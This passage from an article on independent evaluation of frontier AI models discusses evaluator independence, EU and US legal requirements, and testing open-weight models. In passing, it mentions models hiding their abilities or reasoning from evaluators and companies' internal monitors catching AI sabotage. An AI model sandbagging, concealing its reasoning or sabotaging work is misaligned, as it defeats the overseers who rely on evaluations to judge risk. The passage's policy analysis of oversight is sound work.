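A pooled fund removes evaluators' fear of losing a particular client, but they still need developers to give them access. Developers could also jointly influence evaluators if they controlled the fund's board. A single accrediting body could make evaluators more alike. Organisations that depend on it for their licence and income may all adopt the methods it prefers, and any flaw in those methods would then affect every verdict.

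Kalkar and colleagues warn that a badly designed system is open to regulatory capture, in which the overseers come to serve the industry they oversee. They see early signs of this in the idea that evaluators should be embedded in companies, because it makes evaluation on the companies' terms seem normal. But without inside access, nobody could check most of what matters about a company's internal use of AI. It would be better to keep that access and have someone other than the company set its terms. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* similarly warns that a poorly built system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

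### What the law requires

Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. The code makes exceptions if a model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if the company searches early for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one, so a shortage of experts can excuse a company from outside evaluation. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about the qualifications and independence these evaluators need.

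The AI Act also lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can demand access through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code, and has been able to enforce these powers since August 2026. Draft rules that the Future of Life Institute (2026) reviewed in April would make clear that this access includes the model's weights, the infrastructure that runs it and any access the company gives its own employees. Because the Commission does not need the company's permission and can fine it for refusing, it has less reason than METR to worry about future access. It still needs skilled evaluators, and some may come from the same small group, since METR already has a contract with the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

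California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose their use of outside evaluators but does not require them to use any. They must publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which may cover assurances to evaluators, though it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A company could comply without disclosing who paid the evaluator or which of the company's assurances the evaluator could not check.

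Most other American measures concern who may evaluate and how often. Kalkar and colleagues describe the state laws and the FRONTIER AI Act. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) covers the more recent federal proposals.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in July 2026 | Requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 |
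| California SB 813 | Passed in September 2026 | Lets the state designate verification organisations but does not oblige anyone to use them |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed in May 2026 | Creates a pilot with up to five verification organisations |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress in July 2026 and since revised; not law | As introduced, would require assessments every six months by organisations licensed through the Commerce Department |
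| MONITOR Act | Proposed in Congress; not law | Would require government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer; not law | Would place government evaluators inside AI companies |

The Illinois audit covers compliance with the law's requirements, so an auditor might confirm that a company had followed its published framework even if the framework was weak. California's SB 813 could give an evaluator a mark of quality, but a developer that disliked the designated organisations could hire a different evaluator or none.

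The SAFE AI Act would do the most to end evaluators' dependence on companies' invitations and fees, because the government would choose and pay the evaluators who work inside the companies. It could also give them a legal right to evidence that a company would refuse to show METR. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and several generations of models could appear in that time. Government evaluators might also grow close to the staff they see every day, or hope to work for the company later. A government that buys a company's models, or wants its own country's companies to win, also has a stake in the findings. Publishing the findings and rotating evaluators between companies could reduce these risks, although each new team would need time to learn how a company works.

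Few governments elsewhere have gone this far. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions and found that 90 provided for self-assessment and 30 allowed for an independent third party, with some doing both. The requirements for independence came mostly from financial supervision and data protection rather than AI law. Such rules can put an experienced regulator in charge, but an expert in bank security may not know how to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities.

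### Evaluation without the company

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by testing a model without the developer's help. METR did this with DeepSeek and Qwen models between February and June 2025. Because the weights were public, METR could choose which version to test and when, and could publish without anyone's approval. Others could check the results by testing the same weights.

Public weights also let evaluators retrain a model and inspect its internals, which developers of private models seldom permit. Evaluators can download the released weights themselves, so they do not have to rely on the developer's word that they are testing the released version.

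But an outsider cannot tell from a model's weights how the developer produced them, and may not know whether the training data included the test questions or whether the developer trained the model to hide its reasoning. An outsider also cannot see the developer's own test results, internal incidents, monitoring systems or unreleased models. METR had to trust OpenAI's answers to such questions about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but it would have no answers without a company's involvement.

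The timing is also worse, because an outsider can normally start only after release, when people have already downloaded the weights and the developer cannot recall them. An outsider who finds a danger can still warn users and governments but cannot prevent the release. With closed models such as Claude and GPT, an outsider also has only a customer's access.

This kind of evaluation is therefore most useful for checking claims about what a released model can do. If a developer reported that its model failed a hacking test, a separate team could test the same version itself, and the developer could not stop the team from publishing a different result. Checking whether the company's internal monitors would catch sabotage still requires access inside the company.
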